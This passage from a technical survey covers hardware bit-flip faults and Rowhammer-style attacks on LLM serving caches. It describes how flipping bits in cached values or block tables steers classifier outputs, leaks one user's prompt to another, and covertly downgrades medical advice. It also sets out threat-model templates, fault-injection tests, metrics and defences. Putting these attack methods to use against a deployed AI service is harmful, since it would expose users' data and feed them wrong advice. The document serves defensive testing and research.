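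The number format probably explains why flipping bit 12 or 13 can cause a collapse, even though either flip makes 0.5 almost vanish. A number with a magnitude of 2 or more already has its highest exponent bit, bit 14, set, so flipping that bit makes the number tiny, while flipping bit 12 or 13 makes it enormous. For most smaller numbers, the effects are reversed. If about one in six of the tested values had a magnitude of 2 or more, bits 12 and 13 would each cause a collapse in about 17% of trials and bit 14 in about 83%. The measured rates were 16% for each of bits 12 and 13 and 85% for bit 14.

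In 1,797 of the 2,400 trials, the flip changed some of the simultaneous answers but not others, and in another 325 it changed none. The average share of changed answers stayed between 43.9% and 46.7% whether 2 or 32 requests ran together, so the same flip changes more answers when the engine is handling more requests.

### Which requests a flip reaches, and for how long

A flip in one prefix block should not affect requests that never read it. Yamamoto and Matsuura checked this in 120 trials with two groups of requests that had different prefixes. Between 28.3% and 90.0% of answers changed in the group with the damaged prefix, depending on the bit, and none changed in the other group. An operator who watches only the average quality of a large service could therefore miss a fault that affects everyone using one assistant.

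The next experiment tracked the damage over time. In each of 240 runs, the researchers flipped one bit and then sent 100 requests one after another, 24,000 in total. The rate of changed answers did not decline significantly, and the damaged block stayed in the cache throughout.

| Flipped bit | Answers changed, Qwen3-8B | Answers changed, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 31.7% | 33.8% |
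| Highest mantissa bit | 52.3% | 46.7% |
| Highest exponent bit | 91.4% | 100% |
| Sign | 49.9% | 48.7% |

At a rate of 0.317, a flip in the least significant bit of one number would alter about 3,170 answers over 10,000 requests. The experiment followed each flip for only 100 requests, so extrapolating to 10,000 depends mainly on how the engine works. The engine does not need to rewrite a full prefix block, so the wrong number stays until the engine evicts the block.

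The rate is also an average over 30 flips in random places. In the earlier experiment, 54 of the 150 flips in the lowest mantissa bit changed none of the answers tested. A single flip could therefore do far less or far more damage than average.

### A changed answer may still be right

In their follow-up study, Yamamoto and Matsuura found that after flips in the highest mantissa bit, 2.3% of changed answers on MBPP+, a set of programming problems, went from right to wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, 59% did. Sign flips gave almost the same figures, 1.9% and 60%. A program can be written in many correct ways, whereas a wrong name or date usually makes a factual answer wrong.

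This makes a big difference to the estimated harm. If a flip in the highest mantissa bit changes 52.3% of answers, as in the experiment with Qwen3-8B, then 5,230 of every 10,000 answers would change. About 120 of those would go from right to wrong at the programming rate, and about 3,090 at the general-knowledge rate. The second figure is probably too high for short factual answers, because shorter text has fewer chances to change.

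Huang and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they measured accuracy. Memory faults in the KV cache lowered scores on multiple-choice science questions by 0.23 to 0.78 points, depending on the model. Damage to keys and values had about the same effect, and the cache was generally more resilient than the model's weights. The small drop in scores is compatible with the large share of changed answers in the vLLM experiments. A fault affects a multiple-choice score only if it changes the chosen option, while a single different word counts as a change when full texts are compared.

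### Steering an answer with one bit

A random flip produces an unpredictable answer, but an attacker who chooses which bit to flip can make the model give a particular answer. In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) used a public version of a model to find suitable places in its cache, then flipped one bit at such a place in versions fine-tuned for other tasks. Across five models and four sets of multiple-choice or classification questions, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer in at least 97% of cases, whatever the question.

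A very large value can outweigh everything else in attention, which would explain why the question no longer matters. Yamamoto and Matsuura's flips in the highest exponent bit mostly turned longer answers into obvious nonsense. The same kind of damage can go unnoticed in a classifier that outputs one of a few labels, because every label looks like a normal answer. CacheTrap is therefore a serious result for classifiers, but it doesn't show that flipping one bit can make a chatbot write a chosen paragraph.

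Al Nahian and colleagues also say that they carried out the complete attack on an A6000 with real flips, but their evidence does not quite match this. The repeatable flip they document is in bit 0 of the upper byte of a 16-bit number, which is bit 8 of the whole number. In the FP16 format they describe, bit 8 belongs to the mantissa, but their attack flips the highest exponent bit. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite the work as confirming a physical flip in cached values, whereas Wang and colleagues describe it as a separate reproduction of GPUHammer's benchmark.

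### BlockJack and the wrong block number

BlockJack, an attack by Wang and colleagues, changes a number in the block table and leaves the keys and values alone. In the earlier example, request A's second entry held 5 instead of 1, which led the model to B's text. In binary, 1 is 001 and 5 is 101, so flipping one bit is enough to cause this error. The wrong entry affects every layer and every later decode step until someone corrects it.

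Only some flips in a block table entry lead to a usable block. Each entry is a 32-bit integer, but the engine in the physical tests had 512 blocks, whose numbers fit into nine bits. A flip in any of the other 23 bits would point outside the pool. The engine's table took up 8 KiB, whereas the values in the six shared blocks of Qwen3-8B occupy 6.75 MiB, over 800 times as much. Accidental flips will therefore hit cached values far more often than the table, but a flip in the table can replace the text of 16 tokens at once.

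Wang and colleagues first changed entries in software. In their main example, one user asks about treatment for stage 2 lung cancer and another about flu. After the change, the reply to the second user discusses lung cancer. The test exposed the victim's text in all seven models they tried, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Not every wrong entry leaks something. When the entry pointed to a block of fixed template text instead, the reply was a single token, and another combination produced a refusal.

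They reproduced both kinds of harm, disclosure and altered answers, in SGLang and in Sonar, an engine derived from vLLM. They tested two of SGLang's attention programs. With one, a single wrong entry redirected a full page of 16 tokens. The other looks up each token separately, so redirecting 16 tokens takes 16 wrong entries.

### Less urgent medical advice

To study altered answers, Wang and colleagues built 248 scenarios from real patients' messages to an online medical service. Each scenario paired the patient's description of the symptoms with the attacker's harmless version in the same format, such as mild chest pain after a heavy meal. The changed entry made the model read the attacker's version instead of the patient's.

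They counted a covert downgrade when the new answer recommended less urgent care and still seemed to fit the patient's question. Five language models judged the answers. The lowest and highest rates for each model were:

| Model giving the advice | Covert downgrades |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 30.2–41.1% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 29.0–38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6–37.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.2–28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1–26.4% |
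| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1–19.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.2–31.9% |

The overall range of 5.2% to 41.1% reflects differences between the judges as well as the models. For Llama-3.2-1B, one judge found six times as many covert downgrades as another did in the same answers. But the Gemma models were among the worst three under every judge, so the choice of judge doesn't fully explain the differences between models.

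The attacker's wording affected the results as one would expect if the model was basing its advice on the wrong symptoms. When the attacker described a somewhat more serious condition, the share of less urgent recommendations fell by 7.8 to 12.9 percentage points. A harmless complaint on a different topic lowered the urgency about as often as one on the same topic, but fewer of the answers fitted the patient's question. A service for one medical speciality is therefore a better target than a general chatbot, since its users ask about similar things.

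### Physical tests of BlockJack

For the physical tests, Wang and colleagues ran a CPU version of vLLM with Llama-3.2-1B on a machine with DDR4 memory they knew was susceptible. They made 20 attempts, which they call campaigns, each lasting up to 90 minutes. A campaign succeeded if a real flip changed the intended entry and the expected text then appeared in the reply.

| Result | Disclosure | Altered answer |
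|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that succeeded | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Campaigns that changed the entry but not the reply as expected | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Campaigns without the intended change | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Changed entries that led to the expected text | 7 of 13 | 53 of 57 |

Three of the disclosure campaigns ran out of time before finding a bit flip that suited the block numbers. Once the researchers had a suitable flip, repeating it took a median of about 15 seconds.

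The success rates depend on the two aids mentioned earlier, a kernel module that placed the block table and an engine paused during hammering. Without the pause, the engine and the hammering program competed for memory access, which slowed the hammering. The researchers also tried placing the table without the module, which worked in 36 of 302 attempts (12%). Each attempt took several minutes, and each failure required a full restart.

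The medical results come from separate software tests, so multiplying the two sets of percentages would not give the risk to a patient.

### The dispute over plausibility

Yamamoto and Matsuura sent their findings and a patch that adds a checksum to vLLM's maintainers on 8 April 2026. The maintainers declined the patch because they did not consider the threat plausible in current deployments. Wang and colleagues reported the block-table fault on 15 September, and the maintainers confirmed it as a vulnerability a week later. vLLM has since proposed its own patch, which checks block-table entries before the engine uses them.

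Both decisions can be right because they concern different faults and partly different questions. The April decision was about likelihood, and the evidence for an attack on a chosen prefix block consisted of flips made in software. At that time, ECC still stopped every published Rowhammer attack on GPUs. To confirm the September report, the maintainers only had to establish that the engine would follow a wrong entry into another request's block. Wang and colleagues do not say what persuaded the maintainers, but they could show a breach of confidentiality as well as a wrong answer, and their paper includes real flips.

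GPUThor weakened one argument for the April decision by defeating ECC on the A6000. The other obstacles remain:

| Stage of an attack | Values in a shared prefix block | Block table in main memory | Block table in GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the data in software alters answers | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Real flips occur in this kind of memory | Shown for some GDDR6 cards | Shown for DDR4 | Shown for some GDDR6 cards |
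| A real flip hits the live cache data and alters an answer | Not shown | Shown with both aids | Not shown |
| An ordinary tenant does all of this unaided | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The last column describes vLLM's newer runner on a GPU. Wang and colleagues tested this case in software on an RTX 4090, one of the cards on which GPUThor produced no flips. They leave a complete attack through GPU memory to future work.

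Yamamoto and Matsuura argue for protecting prefix blocks before anyone completes such an attack. Their damage measurements support this even if no one attacks, because a flip from ordinary wear or radiation would have the same effect on a GPU without ECC. The measurements do not show how often such flips occur.

An attacker might also avoid the hardest step, which is getting a chosen piece of the cache onto a weak memory cell. Taking over the GPU's page tables, as in GPUBreach, could let them write to the cache or the block table directly. Nobody has demonstrated this against a running KV cache. If it works, checks on the cache alone would offer limited protection, since Lin and colleagues have already used the same access to rewrite the code that models run on.

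## Writing the threat model and testing it reproducibly

vLLM's maintainers and the researchers who reported bit flips disagreed mainly about whether anyone could cause them, and the experiments measured only the effect of flips that had already happened. Writing the threat model down before the first test keeps these two matters apart. It also tells a second team exactly what to repeat.

### A template, filled in for one assistant

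The example in the table is the company assistant for travel rules, now running on a GPU that the company rents and shares with a stranger. Its system prompt is 2,000 tokens long, including the chat template's markers. With 16 tokens per block, it fills exactly 125 blocks, which take up 281 MiB on Qwen3-8B.

| Field | What to write down | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The cached data and the answers that depend on it | The 125 shared prefix blocks and every answer the model computes from them |
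| Declared computation | Weights, precision, reuse policy, the request's tokens | Qwen3-8B, identified by a hash of its weights; no adapter; BF16; ordinary prefix caching; system prompt plus question |
| Adversary and access | Who acts, and what they can read, write and time | Another customer's program on the same GPU, able to flip one bit in the GPU's memory but not to read or write the engine's data directly |
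| Knowledge | What they must know beforehand | Which public model the assistant uses and that it is busy; not which physical memory holds the blocks |
| Timing window | When the change has an effect | From the moment a block is full until the engine evicts it |
| Integrity condition violated | Lookup, mapping, content or lifetime | Content |
| Goal | What the adversary wants to happen | Employees follow a wrong travel rule and suspect nothing |
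| Success criterion | A result that a tester can observe | An answer that was right in the clean run now states a wrong rule and still reads normally; gibberish counts as a failure |
| Configuration | Engine version, model, precision, cache settings, hardware | vLLM 0.29.0; Qwen3-8B; BF16 cache; prefix caching on, 16-token blocks, no salt; RTX A6000 with ECC off |

Each threat model should cover one integrity condition, because its other entries depend on that condition. For example, the timing window is much shorter for a wrong block-table entry than for a shared prefix block, which can stay exposed for hours. In Wang and colleagues' attack, the window opens once the foreign block holds its data and the reading request has made its last prefill write through the entry, and it closes when that request ends. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite traces from a large provider in which 99% of cached blocks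 were last reused within 97 seconds, while blocks of system prompts remained in use for up to 1,200 minutes.

The knowledge field affects how the experiment must run. Al Nahian and colleagues searched for vulnerable bits on a public version of the model because their attacker doesn't know the victim's fine-tuned weights. Searching on the victim's own weights would have tested a stronger attacker. In the travel example, the attacker doesn't know where the blocks are, so the tester should flip bits at random places and report the average result rather than the worst one.

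### Getting two clean runs to agree

A tester compares answers before and after a fault, so answers must not change for other reasons. The tester first sets the engine to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If the service needs random sampling, the tester fixes the seed of every request instead.

Neither measure removes the rounding differences that come from batching. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one fixed prompt on Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding in vLLM. The output was the same when the prompt ran alone, in batches of 32 or 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts, but in a batch of 8 copies it changed at token 58. A tester who tried only batches of 1 and 32 would have concluded that batching has no effect.

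Both vLLM and SGLang have modes that are meant to prevent this. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked whether the logits stayed identical, bit for bit, when an engine processed the same tokens in different ways. These are the numbers of identical pairs for vLLM with one attention program:

| Mode and model | Different batches | Prompt split into different chunks | Prefill against decode | Cached prefix against none |
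|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, Llama3.1-8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Batch-invariant, Llama3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Default, Gemma3-4B | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Batch-invariant, Gemma3-4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |

The last column matters most for cache integrity. In default mode, logits computed from a healthy cached prefix differed slightly from freshly computed ones in 11 of 14 comparisons. A test that required bit-identical logits would therefore report corruption in most healthy cases. The special mode solves this for the Llama model but not for the Gemma model, so each operator has to check the model in use. Different logits often still produce the same tokens, so a test that compares answers tolerates more of these differences.

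vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page of the project's documentation, describes how to turn the mode on with one environment variable. The mode is still in beta, needs a fairly recent GPU and may slow the engine down. Qwen3-8B is on the list of tested models. For offline tests, vLLM's example script offers an alternative, which is to switch off multiprocessing so that the engine schedules requests in the same order each time. Both settings make the test engine differ from the production engine. It is worth repeating a smaller number of trials with the production settings to see whether the effect is still visible above the extra noise.

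Agreement between runs doesn't prove that either run was right. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can be deterministic and still compute something other than the intended model. If a block is already damaged when the tester records the baseline, every later run will match the damaged baseline. Each series should therefore start with an empty cache, in memory and on disk.

The noise floor comes from control trials that go through every step except the fault. Yamamoto and Matsuura ran ten such trials at each of six batch sizes, and every answer matched its baseline. But when they let the engine evict and recompute a block, small differences appeared without any fault, and they confirmed this in 210 further control runs. A control therefore has to include the same evictions and recomputations as the trial it calibrates.

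### Injecting one fault

One trial on the travel assistant could run like this, on an isolated machine that serves no real users:

1. Start the engine with an empty cache, send the test questions once and discard the answers.
2. Send the questions again and save the answers as the baseline.
3. Make the engine evict the blocks of the individual questions and recompute those of the system prompt.
4. Flip one bit in a system-prompt block, then read the number back to confirm the change.
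5. Send the same questions in the same order and batches, and save the answers.
6. Check that the damaged block is still in the cache and still holds the wrong number.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. Without it, the engine reuses the state it cached for each question when the system prompt was intact, so only the last few tokens of the question and the newly generated tokens read the damaged block, as in a later turn of a conversation. To imitate a new conversation, the test must make the engine compute the question's state from the damaged prompt. Recomputing it this way raised the share of TriviaQA answers that changed from 0.26% to 0.53% in Yamamoto and Matsuura's follow-up study.

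Step 6 guards against a misleadingly low result. Suppose a flip changes half of all answers, but the engine evicts the block after 60 of 100 requests and recomputes it correctly. The tester then counts about 30 changed answers and might conclude that the damage fades. Yamamoto and Matsuura checked after every 25 requests that the block had survived. A tester should also log the block's number and generation, since the same physical block may have been reused for other data.

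A few trials with a fault that is almost certain to have an effect will show whether the injection works. In the follow-up study, the researchers did this by flipping the highest exponent bit at three places, and the answers collapsed at two of them. If even that flip changes nothing, the test code is probably writing to the wrong place.

The other integrity conditions need other faults, one type per series:

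| Condition | Fault to inject |
|---|---|
| Lookup | Return state that a worker with a different adapter or precision computed for the same text |
| Mapping | Replace one block-table entry with the number of another test request's block |
| Content | Flip one bit in a full block |
| Lifetime | Mark a block as ready before the engine has filled it |

Where the tester should inject a mapping fault depends on the engine version. vLLM's newer runner keeps no copy of the block table in main memory, so when Wang and colleagues overwrote an entry on the GPU, it stayed wrong. The older runner copies the table from main memory to the GPU before every step, which would undo such a change almost at once. The same test code could therefore find a serious problem in one version and none in the other, although both follow wrong entries.

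Each series should vary one factor and keep everything else fixed. Wang and colleagues kept the patient's message the same and changed either the topic of the attacker's text or the severity of the symptoms in it, so they could tell the two effects apart. For the travel assistant, the first series might vary the bit's position in the number, with the layer, token and block chosen at random and the questions kept the same.

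### Counting changed answers

Yamamoto and Matsuura use three measures. Take a trial with $n$ requests, and let $y_i$ be the clean answer to request $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the answer after the fault, both as sequences of tokens. The token change rate is the share of answers that differ in any way:

$$\text{TCR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i \ne \hat{y}_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The token difference ratio describes how much a single answer changed. It compares the two answers position by position, up to the length $L$ of the longer one, and counts a missing token as a difference:

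$$\text{TDR}_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}[y_{i,j} \ne \hat{y}_{i,j}]$$

The output change rate is the share of $m$ trials in which at least one answer changed:

$$\text{OCR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\text{TCR}_t > 0]$$

Suppose a tester runs three trials with four questions each. No answer changes in the first trial, one changes in the second and two change in the third. The token change rates are 0, 0.25 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. The output change rate is 2/3.

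The output change rate depends on how many requests a trial contains. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of changing, a trial with 2 requests would show a change 36% of the time, and a trial with 32 requests would almost always show one. Readers can therefore compare this rate across studies only if the trials are the same size. The mean token change rate doesn't have this problem.

### Why similar text can be wrong

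Now suppose the clean answer to an employee is "Meals over 30 euros need a receipt", and treat each word as one token. Two faults lead to two different answers:

| Answer after the fault | Positions that differ | TDR | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meals over 80 euros need a receipt" | 1 of 7 | 0.14 | No |
| "All meals over 30 euros need a receipt" | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | Yes |

The extra word at the front moves every later word by one place, so the harmless answer gets the worst possible score. Measures that allow for such shifts do better but still give the answer with the wrong number a high score. ROUGE-L, based on the longest sequence of words two texts share, scores the wrong answer 0.86 out of 1. A 100-word answer with one wrong number would score 0.99. When a bit flip turned helium into oxygen in one of Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests, the score was 0.951.

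A tester has to ask whether the answer is still right. In their follow-up study, Yamamoto and Matsuura looked only at answers that had been correct before the flip. They recorded how many changed and how many became wrong. These are the results for new conversations and the highest mantissa bit:

| Task | Changed | Became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
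| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| TriviaQA (short facts) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

The harm is practically equal on the programming and trivia tasks, although the programming task looks about 25 times as vulnerable when judged by changed answers. All the figures in a calculation also have to come from the same task. Multiplying the 52.3% change rate for long chat answers by the 59% from TriviaQA gives about 3,090 wrong answers in 10,000, but using TriviaQA's own change rate gives about 31.

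In the same study, changing which requests were batched together altered 11% of the programming answers, almost as many as a bit flip did, but made none of them wrong. On MMLU-Pro, it made 1.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a bit flip. A tester who compared a clean run with a damaged run under different batching could therefore mistake much of this variation for damage.

The choice of questions affects the result too. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question without any fault and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. On TriviaQA, 11% of the questions were fragile and accounted for all the harm. On MMLU-Pro, half were fragile and accounted for 95% of it. An operator can use this to adapt a measured rate to real traffic. If a share $f$ of requests is fragile, the overall harm rate is

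$$h = f\,h_{\text{fragile}} + (1-f)\,h_{\text{other}}$$

The MMLU-Pro rates are 7.3% for fragile questions and 0.37% for the others. The formula gives 3.8% when half the questions are fragile, which matches the measured rate, and about 1.1% when one in ten is. The classification isn't perfect, because 16 samples miss some questions that the model rarely gets wrong. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all 16 samples will be right in 44% of cases ($0.95^{16}$).

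Automatic scoring introduces errors. The TriviaQA scorer rejected "Tamar River" because the list of accepted answers had only "Tamar". When the researchers read the changed answers themselves, the share counted as harmful fell from 59% to 47%. Scorers can make the opposite error when they check rules of conduct. In one task the system prompt forbade medical advice, and after some flips the model politely refused and then gave advice anyway. A scorer that looks only for a refusal would pass these answers.

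### A measure for one kind of harm

Many services have no list of correct answers. Wang and colleagues' covert downgrade rate for medical advice needs none, because it compares the altered answer with the clean one. A judge places the recommended care on a four-step scale from benign to emergency, once for the clean answer and once for the altered one. The judge also decides whether a patient would notice that the altered answer doesn't fit the question. With $s$ for the urgency of the recommended care, the rate over $n$ scenarios is

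$$\text{CDR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s(\hat{y}_i) < s(y_i)] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \text{ fits question } i]$$

A similar measure for the travel assistant could be whether the altered answer still responds to the employee's question but allows an expense that the clean answer forbids.

The judges were language models, so Wang and colleagues first tested them on 700 pairs of questions and answers. Half the answers belonged to the question, and the other half came from patients with a different complaint. The five judges they kept wrongly flagged 1.4% to 9.4% of the matching answers and correctly flagged 89.4% to 98.9% of the mismatched ones.

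Even good judges can distort a low rate. Suppose 100 altered answers recommend less urgent care, but only 10 of them fit the patient's question. A judge with the worst figure on both counts would accept about 9 of those 10, and also about 10 of the 90 that don't fit. The count would be 19 instead of 10. A tester can correct for this. If a judge flags a share $m$ of the answers as mismatched, with a false positive rate $a$ and a true positive rate $b$, the true share is about

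$$\frac{m - a}{b - a}$$

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the real answers as on the calibration pairs, which is doubtful here. On the same set of altered answers, the judge Selene flagged 7.7% as not fitting the question and the judge Qwen2.5 flagged 46.4%. For any error rates within the published ranges, the formula gives incompatible estimates of the true share of answers that don't fit, at most about 7% from Selene's figure and at least 41% from Qwen2.5's.

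The calibration pairs were probably too easy. An answer about a rash to a question about chest pain is obviously wrong, whereas the altered answers in the main experiment were about the same complaint as the question. The calibration may also have drawn the line between "fits" and "doesn't fit" at a different point on the judges' three-step scale. Either way, a tester should calibrate on pairs that are as hard to tell apart as the real cases, and have people label some of those pairs.

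The calibration also didn't test whether the judges rank urgency correctly, which is the other half of the measure. A useful control is to have the judges compare two clean answers that differ only because of batching, since any downgrades they report there are noise.

### How many trials are enough

Zero events in a test doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If an event has probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

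$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 60 control trials without a difference therefore show, with 95% confidence, that noise affects at most 5% of trials. Yamamoto and Matsuura's checksum detected all 120 flips, so at the same confidence level it misses at most 2.5% of flips. Bounding a rate at 1% takes 300 trials without an event, and bounding it at 0.1% takes 3,000.

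These bounds apply to the mixture of conditions in the test. Only ten of the control trials used batches of 32, so for that batch size alone the upper bound on the noise rate is 26%. (This comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few trials.) The 120 detections covered four bit positions with 30 flips each, so the bound on the miss rate for any one position is about 10%. The count alone doesn't show that every bit would give the same result, though the checksum's design may give good reason to expect it.

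The margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 18 percentage points with 30 independent trials. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 384 trials.

Independence is the hard part. A hundred requests that read the same damaged number are not a hundred separate tests of what damaged numbers do. If groups of $k$ results have a correlation $\rho$ within each group, $n$ results are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

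independent ones. With 100 requests per flip and a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two. To learn about flips in general, a tester should therefore add more flips before adding more requests per flip.

Yamamoto and Matsuura's follow-up study has 188,340 combinations of a bit flip and a question, but the flips come from only 30 places in the cache. In the programming task, one bit position had 20 harmful results out of 6,780, all on the same four questions. Treating the 6,780 results as independent would give an interval of 1.7 to 4.2 harmed answers per thousand. The researchers instead used a two-way cluster bootstrap. They repeatedly resampled the places and questions with replacement, recalculated the rate each time and took the range that contained 95% of the results. This gave an interval of 0 to 8.0 per thousand, which doesn't rule out that the harm in this task is close to zero.

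They also wrote down their main hypotheses before running the larger tests, used questions they had not used to form those hypotheses, and required stronger evidence when they tested the same hypothesis several times. An operator who tries 16 bit positions and reports the most alarming one should do the same.

### How bad it is and whether anyone can do it

For an accidental fault, the expected number of harmed answers per year is a product of three numbers:

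$$\text{harm} = r \times N \times h$$

Here $r$ is the number of flips per year that land in the prefix blocks, $N$ is the number of requests that read the damaged block before the engine evicts it, and $h$ is the share of answers that become wrong. Software fault injection measures $h$, and the operator can estimate $N$ from traffic. Together, $h$ and $N$ describe severity. Fault injection does not measure $r$, because the tester causes every flip.

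The length of the system prompt affects $r$. The values in the travel assistant's 125 blocks take up 141 MiB. Counting a gigabyte as a billion bytes, a flip at a random place in an A6000's 48 GB of memory has about a 1 in 325 chance of hitting one of them. For the six blocks in Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiments, on a machine with 128 GB, the chance is 1 in 18,000.

An attacker does not hit bits at random, so reachability depends on whether the attacker can carry out each of the three steps that Yamamoto and Matsuura list. First, the attacker has to learn that the prefix is in the cache, which other researchers have done by measuring response times. Second, the attacker has to flip the chosen bit. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite physical flips of the highest mantissa and highest exponent bits in 16-bit numbers, but none of the sign bit, so their sign-bit results describe the severity of a flip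 that nobody has yet produced this way. Third, the attacker has to place the flip in a long-lived prefix block, which nobody has shown.

A single score can hide the difference between severity and reachability. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates flaws from 0 to 10. In the follow-up study, the researchers raised the score of their own report from 1.8 to 5.3. Classing the attack as possible from software on the machine, without physical access, would alone have raised it to 2.5. The rest of the increase came from counting a loss of service, because some flips make every answer collapse. Harm to integrity stayed at "low", and the last step is still missing despite the higher score. An operator should read the separate entries behind the score.

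A reachability test should count successes against everything the attacker had to try, including the search for usable memory. Wang and colleagues first searched 637 pieces of memory for usable flips, and only 24 of these (about 4%) suited the attack. In their physical experiments, 11 of 20 campaigns succeeded, as did 60 of 142 periods of hammering. Of these three rates, the 4% is the best guide to how often an attacker would have to start again, though it doesn't account for the help that the researchers gave themselves.

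### Faults in the design and their symptoms

Many weaknesses in a study are visible in its results table, even to a reader who cannot repeat the experiment.

| Fault in the design | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| The attack had no effect in the defence test | Scores are the same with every defence and with none |
| The model fails the task even without a fault | The clean score is at or near zero, or no better than guessing |
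| The injection missed its target | The logged damage is zero, yet the output differs, or the most severe fault changes nothing |
| The engine evicted the damaged block | Many changed answers at first, then suddenly none |
| One run per setting with random sampling | A medium dose looks worse than both a small and a large one |
| Several factors changed at once | Each row of the table has a different model, task and type of damage |
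| Only easy questions | Many changed answers and hardly any wrong ones |
| Clean and damaged runs used different batches | Control trials without a fault also show changes |

The first three all occur in Hossain and colleagues' results, although their written procedure is better than this suggests. It fixes a random seed and logs the step, layer, head, position and size of every change to a key. A reader of this log would notice at once if a run had damaged nothing, so the most useful habit is to check it before the scores.

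Ganesh and colleagues' experiment is an example of the fifth fault. They did three runs, each with a different share of the cache replaced. Repeating each run five times, with recorded seeds, would have shown whether the collapse at 50% was related to the share replaced.

### What others can rerun

Two of the studies have public code. Huang and colleagues released LLMFI, the program they used for their fault tests. The user specifies the type of fault, where in the model it occurs and when during the computation in a configuration file. The program adds roughly 10 to 15% to the running time. It is built on Hugging Face's Transformers library and runs the model directly, so it is suited to testing how a model reacts to a wrong number, but it can't test a serving engine's block table or shared prefix blocks.

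*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) includes a formal threat model and code for attacks on semantic caches. The tests cover wrong answers and cases in which a false match makes an agent call the wrong tool. Operators of a semantic cache can use the paper as a starting point, but it doesn't cover the KV cache.

The vLLM experiments are harder to repeat exactly. Yamamoto and Matsuura promise that when their paper is published, they will release their test software, prompts, scoring rules, lists of questions, outputs and the hypotheses they fixed in advance. They promised code and data for their first study, but no tools for physical attacks. Wang and colleagues name the exact versions of vLLM, SGLang and Sonar that they tested, which is enough to check whether an engine follows a wrong table entry. Their paper has no link to code of their own.

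Ganesh and colleagues print their algorithm and both prompts in full but give no seeds. Hossain and colleagues give pseudocode and say they don't release complete exploitation tools. An operator who wants to test a production engine will therefore have to write the injection code. This is a small job for a single flipped bit, since its core is one operation on one stored number. Most of the work is in the controls, the scoring and the record of what the block held at each step.

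## Choosing integrity checks and showing that they work

An operator needs several checks, because the four conditions fail in different ways. A checksum can reveal a flipped bit but can't show whether the block belongs to the request that is reading it. Checking the block table can show this but can't reveal a flipped bit. The table below matches the main defences to the conditions they protect.

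| Defence | Condition it protects | Known cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum at each cache hit | Content | None visible with one request at a time | Changes after the check |
| Keyed code on stored blocks | Content and lookup | No measurement on a KV cache | Anyone who holds the key |
| Assignment validation | Mapping | No published figure | Wrong assignments by the scheduler |
| Page tags | Mapping, and lifetime when blocks change hands | Under 1% with up to 8 requests | Blocks never filled; late writes |
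| Ownership monitor | Mapping and lifetime, between users | Up to 4.1% of throughput | Mix-ups within one user's data; flipped bits |
| Cache salt | Lookup, by limiting who shares | Extra copies and recomputation | Faults within a sharing group |
| Dedicated instance | Lookup, mapping and lifetime, between tenants | Lost batching, another copy of the weights | The tenant's own faults; shared hardware |
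| Time limit on reuse | Content, by limiting how long damage lasts | Extra prefill | Damage before the limit |
| Error-correcting memory | Content | 6.25% of memory, up to 10% of speed | Three flips close together |
| Confidential computing | Content, between CPU and GPU | 1–3% if well configured, otherwise up to 40% | Bits in GPU memory; engine bugs |
| Recomputing a sample of answers | All four | Roughly the share recomputed | The customer already has the answer |

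Checks on the block table and on block reuse are a sensible place to start because they catch bugs that have already occurred in ordinary operation and read only a few bytes per block. Checksums become more urgent when the GPU has no error correction or when blocks leave the machine.

### Checksums

Yamamoto and Matsuura added a checksum to vLLM with about 100 lines of code. When a prefix block is full, the engine copies its keys and values from all layers to the CPU, computes a SHA-256 hash of them and stores the hash with the block's other records. The engine repeats the calculation at every cache hit. If the two hashes differ, it evicts the block and recomputes it from the model's weights.

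In Yamamoto and Matsuura's test, the check caught all 120 flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 fault-free requests. Throughput was 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it. With 30 runs per condition and standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.05, the difference is about seven standard errors, too large to be the noise they attribute it to. They call the overhead negligible, but a checksum can't make an engine faster, so something else must have differed between the two conditions, and it could have hidden a real slowdown of around 1%.

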